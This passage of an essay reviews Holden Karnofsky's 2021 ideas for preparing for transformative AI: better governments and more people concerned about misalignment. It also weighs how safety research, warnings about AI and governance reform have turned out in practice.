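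- *Better governments.* Speeding up a country could do good or harm, but giving it more inclusive values and more thoughtful decision-makers should help whether or not it leads.
- *More people who take the problem seriously.* He wanted AI companies and governments to have more staff who expect rapid change, think misaligned AI is a real possibility, and want a good result for the whole world.

The first item has proved less neutral than it looked in 2021. Training on human feedback helped turn language models into products people wanted to use, including ChatGPT, whose success sped up the race. Research on detecting hidden aims or secret loyalties is less likely to have this effect, because it shows what is wrong with a model without making it much more useful to customers.

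Spreading concern about AI has had mixed results. Some people who worried about it became safety researchers, and others founded OpenAI and Anthropic. Warnings about AI probably have to cover the dangers of joining the race to build it as well as those of losing.

Improving government is the safest of the alternatives, and also the slowest. Protecting inspectors general from dismissal, or helping Congress hire people who understand AI, makes entrenchment harder under any US president. This work remains useful even if China catches up, transformative AI arrives decades later than expected, or a different company takes the lead.

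Karnofsky was less sure that money would help. He wrote that people could not relax even if $1 trillion went to the right place, because too few people were paying attention to the problems and nobody had yet worked out clearly enough what to do about them.
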